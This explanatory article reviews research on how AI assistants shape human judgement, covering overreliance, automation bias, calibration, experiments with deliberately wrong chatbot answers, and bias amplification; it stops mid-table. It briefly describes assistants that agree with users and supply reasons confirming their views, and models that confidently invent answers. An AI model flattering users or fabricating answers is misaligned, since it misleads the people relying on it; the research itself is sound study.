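# How AI tools change human judgement and cognitive biases

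## What good judgement is and how a tool's effect on it is measured

People now routinely ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for facts, estimates and second opinions, and psychologists and computer scientists study how the answers affect users' judgement. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making that prediction over and over. An assistant is a language model with a chat window and further training in answering questions and carrying out instructions.

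Suppose a homeowner saving for a new roof guesses that it will cost £8,000. She asks an assistant, which answers £13,000 with a list of reasons, and she settles on £10,000. The change alone does not show whether the assistant improved her estimate. If the roofer's bill comes to £11,000, the change cut her error from £3,000 to £1,000, but if the bill comes to £7,500, the change raised her error from £500 to £2,500.

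Judgement here means forming a belief, estimate or decision under uncertainty, including deciding whether one knows enough to answer at all. A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgement, which means the errors tend in the same direction instead of varying at random. Anchoring is a bias in which an irrelevant number shifts an estimate towards itself. The homeowner anchored on the £13,000 if it was really the price of a roof in another country and still raised her estimate. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and believe what supports a view one already holds. She would show it by asking only for reasons why £8,000 is plenty, and an assistant that tends to agree with its users would supply them.

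### Four things a tool can change

An AI assistant can change four aspects of a person's judgement. Accuracy is how close their estimates come to the truth. Calibration is how well their confidence matches how often they are right. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) gives the usual illustration of a person who reports 70% confidence across many judgements and is right on about 70% of them. Independence means that their errors are not the same as everyone else's. The fourth aspect is their ability after the tool is taken away, which they need both to make estimates unaided and to notice when the assistant is wrong.

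Accuracy and calibration can move in opposite directions. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people solved 20 logic problems from the American law-school admission test with an AI's help. According to the summary in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, scores rose by about three points, while participants overestimated their scores by about four. Calibration matters in practice because people who know they are guessing can check their answers.

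The finding does not hold in every study. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared predicted and actual scores on a final test in an experiment with 704 participants. On average, people underestimated their scores by 0.93 points without AI and 0.53 points with it, and the differences between conditions were not statistically significant. The conditions also did not differ in whether people felt surer of the items they got right than of those they got wrong. The results may disagree because Fernandes and colleagues asked people to rate work they had done with the AI available, which makes it hard to separate one's own contribution from the AI's.

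Independence of errors is a property of groups, so a study of single users will miss it. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) explains that a majority vote is more accurate than its members when each member does better than chance and their errors are not highly correlated, because the errors then cancel out. If eleven people are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 92% of the time. If all eleven instead adopt the answers of the same assistant, which is right 80% of the time, each person's accuracy rises by ten points, but the majority's falls from about 92% to 80%.

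Asking several different assistants may not restore the lost variety. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all well behind today's models, 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which Spiro takes from earlier work. This comparison probably overstates the difference. Each error is the forecast minus an outcome of 0 or 1, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so on hard questions even forecasters who reason separately will have similar errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used ten language models as judges and found an average error correlation of 0.21, though it was higher among the most accurate models. People may not absorb these shared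 errors. Spiro found that Metaculus forecasts shifted towards the models' answers after ChatGPT appeared, but they were also moving towards the true outcomes. Once he allowed for that, he found no statistically significant influence of the models, though the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated.

An experimenter has to take a tool away to measure how well people perform without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), Li, Bianchi and colleagues let people play a Connect Four puzzle with an assistant available, then scored them on a related puzzle that they played alone. Performance with a tool can differ from performance without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students, in which access to GPT-4 raised performance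 in mathematics practice by 48%, but the same students then did 17% worse than the control group on an exam without it.

So whether AI amplifies or distorts judgement has no single answer. The same assistant can make a person more accurate on today's task but also too sure of the result, more likely to make the same mistakes as everyone else, and worse at judging a month later. A study that measures only one of these effects will find the tool helpful or harmful depending on which one it measures.

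### Trust, reliance and the weight of advice

All of these effects depend on how far people act on what a machine tells them. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, the standard review from the era of autopilots and process control, separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust a system but not use it because there is no time to switch it on. They give examples of both too much reliance and too little, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) had called misuse and disuse. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of using them.

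The usual terms for misplaced reliance on AI systems are overreliance and underreliance. Overreliance is accepting a system's wrong output when one could have done better without it. Underreliance is ignoring good advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that overreliance is typically unintentional and lists automation bias among its causes. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own knowledge. Trust questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing behaviour, since people can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

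Experimenters therefore borrow a procedure from research on human advice, called the judge-advisor system. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for instance, participants read a profile of a stranger, chose between two predictions about that person and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and predicted and rated their confidence again. The changes in their predictions and confidence measure the advice's influence.

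For numerical estimates the standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The homeowner moved from £8,000 to £10,000 on advice of £13,000, so her weight of advice is 2,000 / 5,000 = 0.4. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the assistant, and 1 would mean she adopted its figure. The average in experiments with human advisers is also about 0.4. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports 0.38 for recommendations from a company's AI system in a forecasting task, where the final forecasts were more accurate on average than the first ones.

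If two estimates are equally good and their errors are independent, the best weight to put on the advice is 0.5. More generally, if v₁ is the variance of one's own errors and v₂ that of the adviser's, the best weight is v₁ / (v₁ + v₂). Someone whose typical error is twice the adviser's should therefore move 80% of the way towards the advice. By this standard, people often give good advisers too little weight, but they also give some weight to bad ones. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites experiments in which people moved almost 50% of the way towards perfect advice, about 30% towards average advice and about 10% towards persistently bad advice. According to the same review of earlier work, confidence rises after advice whether or not people take it, but reports conflict on whether accuracy also rises.

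The weight of advice measures influence, not benefit, so the homeowner's 0.4 is the same whether the roofer charges £11,000 or £7,500. When a question has a right answer, researchers can better judge whether advice helped by sorting cases according to who was right at the start. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and set out the possible combinations. The informative ones are those where the person and the AI initially disagree.

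| Person's first answer | AI's advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct reliance on oneself |

Studies differ on whether to count it as overreliance when the person and the AI both start out wrong and the person stays wrong. About half of the studies in the review count these cases. Others exclude them because nobody can tell whether the AI had any influence. Including them usually gives a higher rate of overreliance from the same data, so a reported rate means little unless the reader knows which cases were counted.

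### A worked model of reliance

To see how these quantities are related, imagine a person who is right 50% of the time alone, follows correct advice from an AI 90% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. When she does not follow the advice, she gives her own answer. Let q be the probability that the AI is right.

When the AI is right, she follows it in 90% of cases and is right, and in the other 10% her own answer is right half the time, which makes 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.95. When the AI is wrong, she follows it into error in 80% of cases, and in the other 20% her own answer is right half the time, which makes 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. Hence:

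assisted accuracy = 0.95q + 0.10(1 − q)

Her assisted accuracy exceeds the 50% she achieves alone when q is above about 0.47. At q = 0.9, it is 86.5%, far better than her accuracy alone and a little worse than the AI's.

The break-even point is close to her own 50% because she has only a slight ability to tell right advice from wrong. If she followed both equally often, it would be exactly 50%, because she would gain whenever the AI was more accurate than she was. That slight ability lowers it to 47%. It also lets her do better with the AI than either does alone when q is between 0.47 and 0.67, though never by more than 2.5 points.

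At q = 0.9, right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice, so she loses slightly more accuracy by rejecting right advice than by following wrong advice, even though she follows wrong advice 80% of the time. Someone who followed all the right advice and none of the wrong would score 95%. She scores 86.5%, losing 4.5 points by rejecting right advice and 4 by following wrong advice. A warning label that halved her rate of following wrong advice to 40%, but also cut her rate of following right advice to 50%, would lower her score to 70.5%.

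The same tool can make an expert less accurate. If she is right 95% of the time alone and follows the AI's advice at the same rates as before, the AI helps her only if it is right more than about 94% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time (q = 0.9), her accuracy falls from 95% to about 91.5%.

How often people follow advice tells us little about their judgement unless we also know which advice they follow. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who accept two-thirds of its recommendations. Their decisions are 100% accurate if they override only its wrong recommendations, but 33.3% accurate if they override only correct ones.

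The model rests on assumptions that can fail in real cases. One is that the person's accuracy is independent of the AI's, but questions that are hard for one may well be hard for the other. This matters little at q = 0.9. If she is right only 30% of the time when the AI is wrong, but still right 50% of the time overall, the result falls from 86.5% to 86.3%. Another assumption is that following wrong advice always gives a wrong answer. This fits a multiple-choice test better than a page of text, where a mistaken conclusion may come with a useful fact.

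### The comparison decides the verdict

How good a score of 86.5% is depends on the comparison. It is 36.5 points higher than the person would score alone and 3.5 points lower than the AI would score alone. But without the assistant, she might have asked a friend who is right 70% of the time. If she followed the friend's advice at the same rates as the assistant's, she would have scored 69.5%, so the assistant would improve her score by 17 points.

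The right baseline depends on the available alternatives. The person alone is the right baseline when they would otherwise have no help. This is rarer than experiments suggest, since most people with a roof to replace could ring a neighbour or use a search engine. The AI alone matters as a baseline to a hospital or a bank that could let the system decide, but much less to a homeowner, who has to make the decision either way. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds a ceiling to these baselines, the score from optimally combining the information in the person's prediction and the AI's recommendation. A person with the tool can score higher than they would alone and still fall well below that ceiling, without using much of the help available.

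Some of what looks like an effect of AI will be an effect of getting advice from any source. Comparing AI advice with human advice helps separate the two, and the evidence from such comparisons is mixed. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) used the weight of advice to compare the two sources on four tasks. People responded more to AI advice on questions about art, cities and census data, but more to human advice when detecting sarcasm.

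### What short laboratory studies cannot show

Most of the evidence comes from brief experiments, because researchers can be sure that the advice caused the change only if they assign the advice themselves. But the experiments fix several things that vary in life, including how often the AI errs. Experimenters need plenty of wrong advice to observe overreliance, and may plant it. In the worked model, a researcher who ran a study in which half the advice was wrong would find an assisted accuracy of 52.5% and might conclude that the tool is nearly useless, although the same person with the same habits reaches 86.5% when one answer in ten is wrong. The net harm or benefit measured in such a study therefore does not carry over to other settings. The rate at which people follow wrong advice does, although even that may shift once errors become rare and people stop looking for them.

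Studies also often use stand-ins for real users and real AI systems. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and about seven simulated the AI. Twenty had two or more steps, with people committing to an answer before they saw the advice. Researchers need that first answer to measure change, but in ordinary use hardly anyone writes down a guess before typing a question. Having to commit to one may make people think harder than usual. If so, these studies understate everyday reliance.

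The judge-advisor procedure suits a system that issues one recommendation, so it is also hard to apply to conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that an assistant's influence spreads over many turns and that users may accept one part of a reply and reject another, so there is no single moment at which they take or refuse advice. They propose tracking how far a user's draft shifts towards the assistant's text and, for personal advice, measuring outcomes days or weeks later, once the consequences are known. Field research could in principle fill the gap, but it has developed separately from the experiments. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues sorted 143 studies published between 2006 and 2020 into two streams, laboratory experiments and observation inside organisations.

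Long-term effects are hard to study in a laboratory. Raees and Papangelis found that most studies score reliance separately for each interaction, leaving its development over time little explored. Such studies cannot show whether users become more cautious after a bad answer or stop checking after a run of good ones. Experiments that take the tool away tend to do so soon after people have used it. Li and colleagues, for example, gave participants a questionnaire and then the next puzzle. This tests what people carry over from one problem to a similar one, but it cannot measure the effect of asking the assistant first for a year.

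## Why people follow wrong answers from AI

Psychologists first described automation bias in aviation. By the 1990s, flight computers planned routes, calculated fuel use and monitored systems for faults, and crews sometimes relied on them when they should have looked for themselves. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues divided the resulting mistakes into two types. A commission error is following a wrong prompt from an automated aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it.

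*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed buttons when they passed certain points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do, and they knew the aid could fail but the map and gauges were always right. Across 100 events, the aid stayed silent six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

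Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events for which it gave no instruction, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The aid still raised the average number of correct responses from 83.7 to 88.7, because students with it got about 11 more right on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer right on the 12 where it failed. A student who only followed the aid would have scored 88, so students with the aid did hardly better than the aid alone.

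Participants underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka added a second crew member, told some participants that they must verify every instruction, and displayed the word "Verify" on the screen beside each one. None of these measures had a detectable effect on either type of error. Explaining the two types of error to participants beforehand cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but left omission errors unchanged.

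Professional pilots made the same kinds of mistake in a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers. Making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance, but those who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this link only afterwards, so careful pilots may simply feel more accountable. Pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had never appeared, so people's reports that they checked a machine's answer may be unreliable.

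An AI assistant differs from a cockpit aid in ways that could make both errors worse. The aid dealt with a few kinds of event, and pilots could check each prompt against a gauge. An assistant answers almost any question, usually with reasons, and the user may have nothing to check the answer against. A homeowner who asks what a new roof will cost makes a commission error if she bases her budget on a wrong figure from the assistant, and an omission error if she forgets the scaffolding because the reply left it out. Omission errors are harder to count with assistants because nobody has a list of everything a reply should have contained. The main experiments on assistants measure commission errors.

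### Reasoning puzzles with a faulty chatbot

A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5p, but many people first think it costs 10p, which would make the bat £1.10 and the pair £1.20. Psychologists use puzzles like this in the Cognitive Reflection Test to see whether people check the first answer that comes to mind.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used seven such puzzles in three experiments with 1,372 people. Shaw and Nave preregistered the experiments, meaning they filed their hypotheses before collecting data. Participants with access to the assistant could open a chat window to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as often as they liked, or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, and a short rationale for it.

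The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory. Those without an assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with an assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. The other two experiments repeated the comparison under time pressure and with rewards.

| Experiment and condition | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
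|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Time pressure: no limit | 46.9% | 80.0%* | 20.4%* |
| Time pressure: 30 seconds a puzzle | 32.6% | 71.3%* | 12.1%* |
| Rewards: none | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Rewards: money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

*Only people who opened the chat at least twice.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, when the assistant was faulty, people opened the chat on 52.8% of trials and followed the wrong answer on 79.8% of those, or about 42% of all trials with a faulty assistant. Across all three experiments, people who opened the chat and got a wrong answer adopted it in 73.2% of cases. They rejected it and solved the puzzle in 19.7%, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1%.

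Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool but keeps thinking about the problem. The experiments cannot fully separate the two because Shaw and Nave inferred surrender from the final answer. Someone who thought hard but was convinced by the wrong rationale would count as having surrendered. So would someone who had already thought of the tempting wrong answer before the assistant confirmed it. More than half of the answers from people working alone were wrong, so this must have happened often. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is therefore better evidence of harm than the 79.8% figure.

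Access to the assistant also raised people's confidence. In the first experiment, average confidence rose from 65.3% without it to 77.0% with it, even though about half its answers were wrong. Both groups were overconfident, but confidence exceeded accuracy by about 26 points with the assistant, compared with about 20 without it. Participants who got more wrong answers from the assistant were not significantly less confident. In the reward experiment, where people rated their confidence in each answer separately, they were as sure when the assistant was wrong as when it was right.

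A 30-second limit lowered scores with and without the assistant. In that experiment, people followed 74.6% of wrong answers with no limit and 72.3% with one, so the limit did not make them noticeably more likely to follow wrong advice. Correct advice was especially helpful under time pressure. When the assistant was right, frequent users solved 71.3% of the puzzles in 30 seconds, more than twice the rate of people working alone under the same limit.

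Money and feedback had a larger effect. Shaw and Nave gave participants in one group $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its right ones. But payment and feedback improved accuracy even more when people worked alone, so a faulty assistant lowered the rewarded group's accuracy by about 19 points relative to having no assistant, compared with about 12 points in the control group. Since the experiment combined payment with feedback, it is unclear which of them mattered.

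### The loss of "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave scored each answer as right or wrong, but judgement also includes deciding whether one knows enough to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on that decision, with 3,132 people. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so a model trained on text would probably invent them. The model in the study, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

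In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could ask the model. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers, and the share of questions declined fell from 44% to 3%. In a later experiment, the AI's answer appeared on the screen automatically, as summaries now do above search results, and the share fell from 35% to 1%.

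People with AI therefore answered more questions, but got fewer right. Across the conditions without payment, they answered 9.2% correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without AI. The AI's answers must have led some people to get questions wrong that they would have got right alone. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average was 75.9 on a 100-point scale with AI and 29.6 without. A little of that difference may arise because the average included ratings people gave after saying "I don't know", which the group without AI said more often.

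Three of the experiments tested whether money would make people cautious again. A correct answer earned $0.10, a wrong one lost $0.10 and "I don't know" cost nothing, so answering paid only if the chance of being right was better than even. In the experiment that reminded people of this rule before every question, the rate of "I don't know" rose from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. When money was at stake, people with AI also asked for its advice less often and got 16% of the questions right instead of 11%. They still answered far too often, and on these figures lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with about half a cent for people without AI.

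Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but they found no significant sign of this in any of the three experiments that tested it. All five experiments used the same six questions, so other subjects might give different results. The advice was also far worse than people would get from a leading model. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered five of the questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest, which was about the vehicle a character drives in the film *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right. If they do, much of the change would be an improvement.

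### Trained doctors and working programmers

Film trivia and puzzles are unlike most people's work, so it matters whether experts make the same mistakes in their own field. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each could consult diagnostic suggestions from GPT-4o alongside the usual reference sources. Half, chosen at random, got suggestions without errors, and the other half got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. According to the trial's registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, these errors were to be subtle but serious, and trained doctors should be able to identify them.

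Three examiners, who did not know which group a doctor was in, scored the reasoning on each case. Doctors averaged 84.9% with error-free suggestions and 73.3% with flawed ones. The researchers' main estimate, which adjusts for other influences on the scores, is a difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Scores for the correctness of the doctor's leading diagnosis were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

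These averages cover all six cases. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three, the raw gap in reasoning scores on the three flawed cases was about 23 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a flawed suggestion may have been larger.

The trial in Pakistan had no group without AI, so it does not show how much of the gap between its groups came from wrong advice misleading doctors rather than from the loss of good advice. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, proposed to treat the difference as the degree of automation bias. But a doctor who gained from every good suggestion and ignored every bad one would also have scored lower in the group with errors, because she would have had fewer good suggestions to use. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals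 did have a baseline, and incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below it, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. This suggests that wrong advice can do harm beyond the loss of good advice.

Evidence from everyday work is weaker because researchers don't control the advice people receive. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched 14 student and professional developers work for an hour each on their own or open-source projects, and surveyed another 22. They divided the recordings into 2,013 actions, such as reading code or pasting in a suggestion, and 808 of these involved a language model. Using 15 categories of bias they had developed with a cognitive psychologist, they judged 48.8% of all actions to be biased. The most common label for actions involving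 a model was "instant gratification".

Biased actions were more common when developers used a model, but the paper defines its main figure, 56.4%, in two ways. The abstract describes it as the share of biased actions that involved a model, and the introduction as the share of actions with a model that were biased. The abstract's definition implies that about 69% of actions with a model were biased, compared with about 36% of those without. The introduction's definition implies rates of 56% and about 44%.

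Neither version establishes that the models caused the bias. The developers decided when to ask for help, and they may have asked when they were stuck, hurried or working on unfamiliar code. The researchers could see which actions involved a model when they labelled them, and they had designed the 15 categories around work with models, although an older set of categories also gave a higher rate of bias for those actions. The 2,013 actions came from 14 people, so they are much weaker evidence than 2,013 independent observations, because one careless developer can contribute dozens. The study describes in detail how people work with these tools, but it doesn't show how the same developers would have behaved without them.

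### Four explanations

One explanation is that people mistake fluency for competence. A person who gives a clear, well-organised answer often knows the subject, but a language model can write equally well when it is wrong. Digital Health Insights describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which people without medical training, judging pictures of skin conditions, were easily swayed when an AI sounded confident. But nobody has shown that fluency makes automation bias worse overall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the idea plausible but says that none of the studies it identified tested it directly. People also follow wrong advice that isn't fluent, as Skitka's students did when they obeyed terse prompts on a screen. A direct test would give people the same wrong answer with and without polished prose.

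People may also follow wrong answers to save effort. Checking takes work, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer more as an output gets harder to verify. The experiments with payment fit this account, because people who had a reason to make the effort rejected more bad advice. But Skitka's students found the task equally hard with and without the aid, and reported trying equally hard. They also steered no better with the aid, so any effort it saved did not go into steering.

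Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that having an answer available lowers the threshold at which people think they know enough to respond. Suppose someone answers whenever her confidence exceeds 50% and otherwise says "I don't know". An AI assistant could make her answer more often by lowering that threshold to 20%, or by raising her confidence from 30% to 76% with the threshold still at 50%. Reported confidence rose by about that much in the experiment, so the threshold may not have changed. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot yet tell whether people trust the AI, feel less risk in committing to an answer, or don't feel the doubt that would normally make them pause. Comparing equally confident people with and without AI would help to separate these possibilities.

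The remaining explanation is that people learn to trust a system that is usually right and stop checking it. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so expertise gave some protection. The researchers did not test a system that made mistakes from the start, so they cannot say how much the first ten suggestions contributed.

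People may also carry trust from one task to another. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a conceptual paper, argues that we take success in one area as a sign of wider ability. This works fairly well with people, because many human skills depend on general capacities, but less well with language models. A model may describe a film's plot in detail but be unable to give the colour of a turtle that appears in it.

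The evidence for trust is stronger than for the other explanations, though it is mostly correlational. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were much more likely to follow its wrong answers, and Skitka found that students who thought the aid made more errors obeyed fewer of its wrong instructions. But her students underrated the aid's reliability and still obeyed most of its wrong instructions, so people may not check a system even when they have a low opinion of it. The four explanations are compatible. For example, a person who trusts an assistant has less reason to make the effort to check its answers.

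### Is it irrational to follow?

The main objection to these experiments is that the researchers deliberately made the AI give wrong answers. If an assistant is usually right, it makes sense to follow it, and anyone who does will follow its occasional mistakes too. Shaw and Nave accept much of this, writing that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically superior system may even be optimal.

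Their own results support the concession. In the first experiment, the assistant was wrong about half the time, but people who had it still solved about 51% of the puzzles on average, compared with 45.8% for people without it. By the break-even calculation in the previous section, the assistant would have helped as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Leading assistants are right far more often than that on most questions people ask them.

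The objection also weakens a claim by Marcoccia and colleagues, who argue that because their AI was almost always wrong, participants' reliance on it cannot have been sensible delegation. Whether delegation is sensible depends on what people had reason to believe at the time. The participants knew nothing of the model's record on these questions and got no feedback, and many had probably received good answers about films from other assistants. They therefore had little way of knowing that relying on this one was hurting their accuracy.

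Still, rational deference cannot explain every case in which people follow a wrong answer. The aid in Skitka's study was wrong on only 12 of 100 events, but the students knew that the gauges beside it were always right. They could have used the aid to direct their attention and still read the gauge before pressing a button. Following a wrong prompt was therefore a mistake, even though having the aid raised their scores.

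People can also check answers to the reasoning puzzles. For example, adding up the prices shows that the ball cannot cost 10p. Yet people followed 79.8% of the wrong answers, not much less than the 92.7% of right answers they followed. Those who got money and feedback followed fewer wrong answers and more right ones, which suggests that some of the others could have spotted the errors but did not try. Not trying may have been reasonable when they had nothing to gain from a correct answer. But even with money and immediate feedback, people who opened the chat followed most of the wrong answers they got.

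People's confidence in the wrong answers is harder to excuse. Someone can sensibly rely on a source she has not checked, but she should be about as confident as the source is reliable, and less confident when she learns that it is failing. Participants in the first experiment could not have learned that the assistant was failing, so their confidence may reflect good experiences with other assistants. The rewarded group could have learned it from feedback, but Shaw and Nave found no significant difference between their confidence and that of the control group, who got no feedback. However, each person solved only seven puzzles and saw too few failures to show what people learn over months of use.

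People also accept automated mistakes that researchers didn't plant. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultation, cites a study of automated readings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians accepted an incorrect automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants. This acceptance rate is well below those in the puzzle experiments, perhaps because clinicians can read the electrocardiogram themselves. It is still high enough to harm patients, even if the machine is right often enough to be worth using.

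### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite mistake of avoiding or rejecting algorithmic advice even when it is good, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Raees and Papangelis list among its causes people's belief that they can decide well enough alone and their view that the system's advice is inferior. Shaw and Nave cite experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people used an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. They also cite work by Logg, Minson and Moore, who found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's in structured tasks. Seeing a mistake may explain part of the difference between these findings, because a user who has not yet seen the system make one has less reason to avoid it.

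The reward experiment gives a rough idea of how much people lose by not using an AI assistant. In its control group, participants who opened the chat no more than once solved 47.6% of the puzzles for which the assistant had the right answer, while those who used it more solved 77.2%. When the assistant was wrong, the occasional users solved 41.9% and the frequent users 26.8%. Participants chose how much to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and most of the occasional users never saw the advice they avoided. Still, although the assistant was wrong half the time, the frequent users scored about 30 points higher than the occasional users when it was right and only about 15 points lower when it was wrong.

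## How a biased system passes its bias to its users

A biased AI system repeatedly errs in the same direction, so its users can learn the error. Random mistakes can also mislead a user on any one question, but they form no pattern to learn. Users may follow a biased recommendation while it is on the screen and still judge well alone, or they may absorb the bias and apply it without the system.

In bias amplification, a small bias in people's judgements becomes larger in a system trained on those judgements, or in that system's users. A model trained on judgements that lean slightly one way exaggerates the lean, because doing so improves its predictions. When users see the model's output, their later judgements shift towards it. Recommender systems, which learn from clicks, can form similar feedback loops.

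### Sad faces and a neural network

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested each step in a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In the first experiment, 50 people saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, each array for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" for 53.1% of all arrays. Most of this bias came from the first of four blocks, where the figure was 56.7%, compared with 51.9% in the rest.

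The researchers then trained a convolutional neural network, a type of program widely used to classify images, on these 5,000 judgements. When they tested it on 300 new arrays, it classified 65.3% as more sad. That is about 15 points above an even split, compared with about 3 points for the human judgements.

Another 50 people judged 150 arrays alone and chose "more sad" for 49.9% of them. For the next 300 arrays, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. They switched in 32.7% of the cases where the two answers differed. They also became more likely to choose "more sad" in their first answers, before seeing the network's answer for that array. The share rose from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last, and averaged 56.3%.

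The drift in first answers is the important result. People gave these answers before seeing the system's, so they had learned the bias rather than copied it. Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, in which small errors grow into much larger ones, but their experiment ran the loop only once. To show a snowball effect, they would have had to train a second network on the answers of people who had worked with the first.

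### Why the network exaggerates

The network has to give a single answer for each array, so when an array is ambiguous, it can best match people's answers by always choosing the more common one, even if people favor it only slightly. Suppose some arrays are so ambiguous that the faces offer no clue, and people call 53% of them more sad. A program that always answers "more sad" will match people's answers 53% of the time, while one that answers "more sad" at random in 53% of cases will match them only about 50.2% of the time (0.53² + 0.47²).

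When the faces do contain clues, the network can use them instead. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training it on four different sets of labels.

| Labels the network learned from | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|
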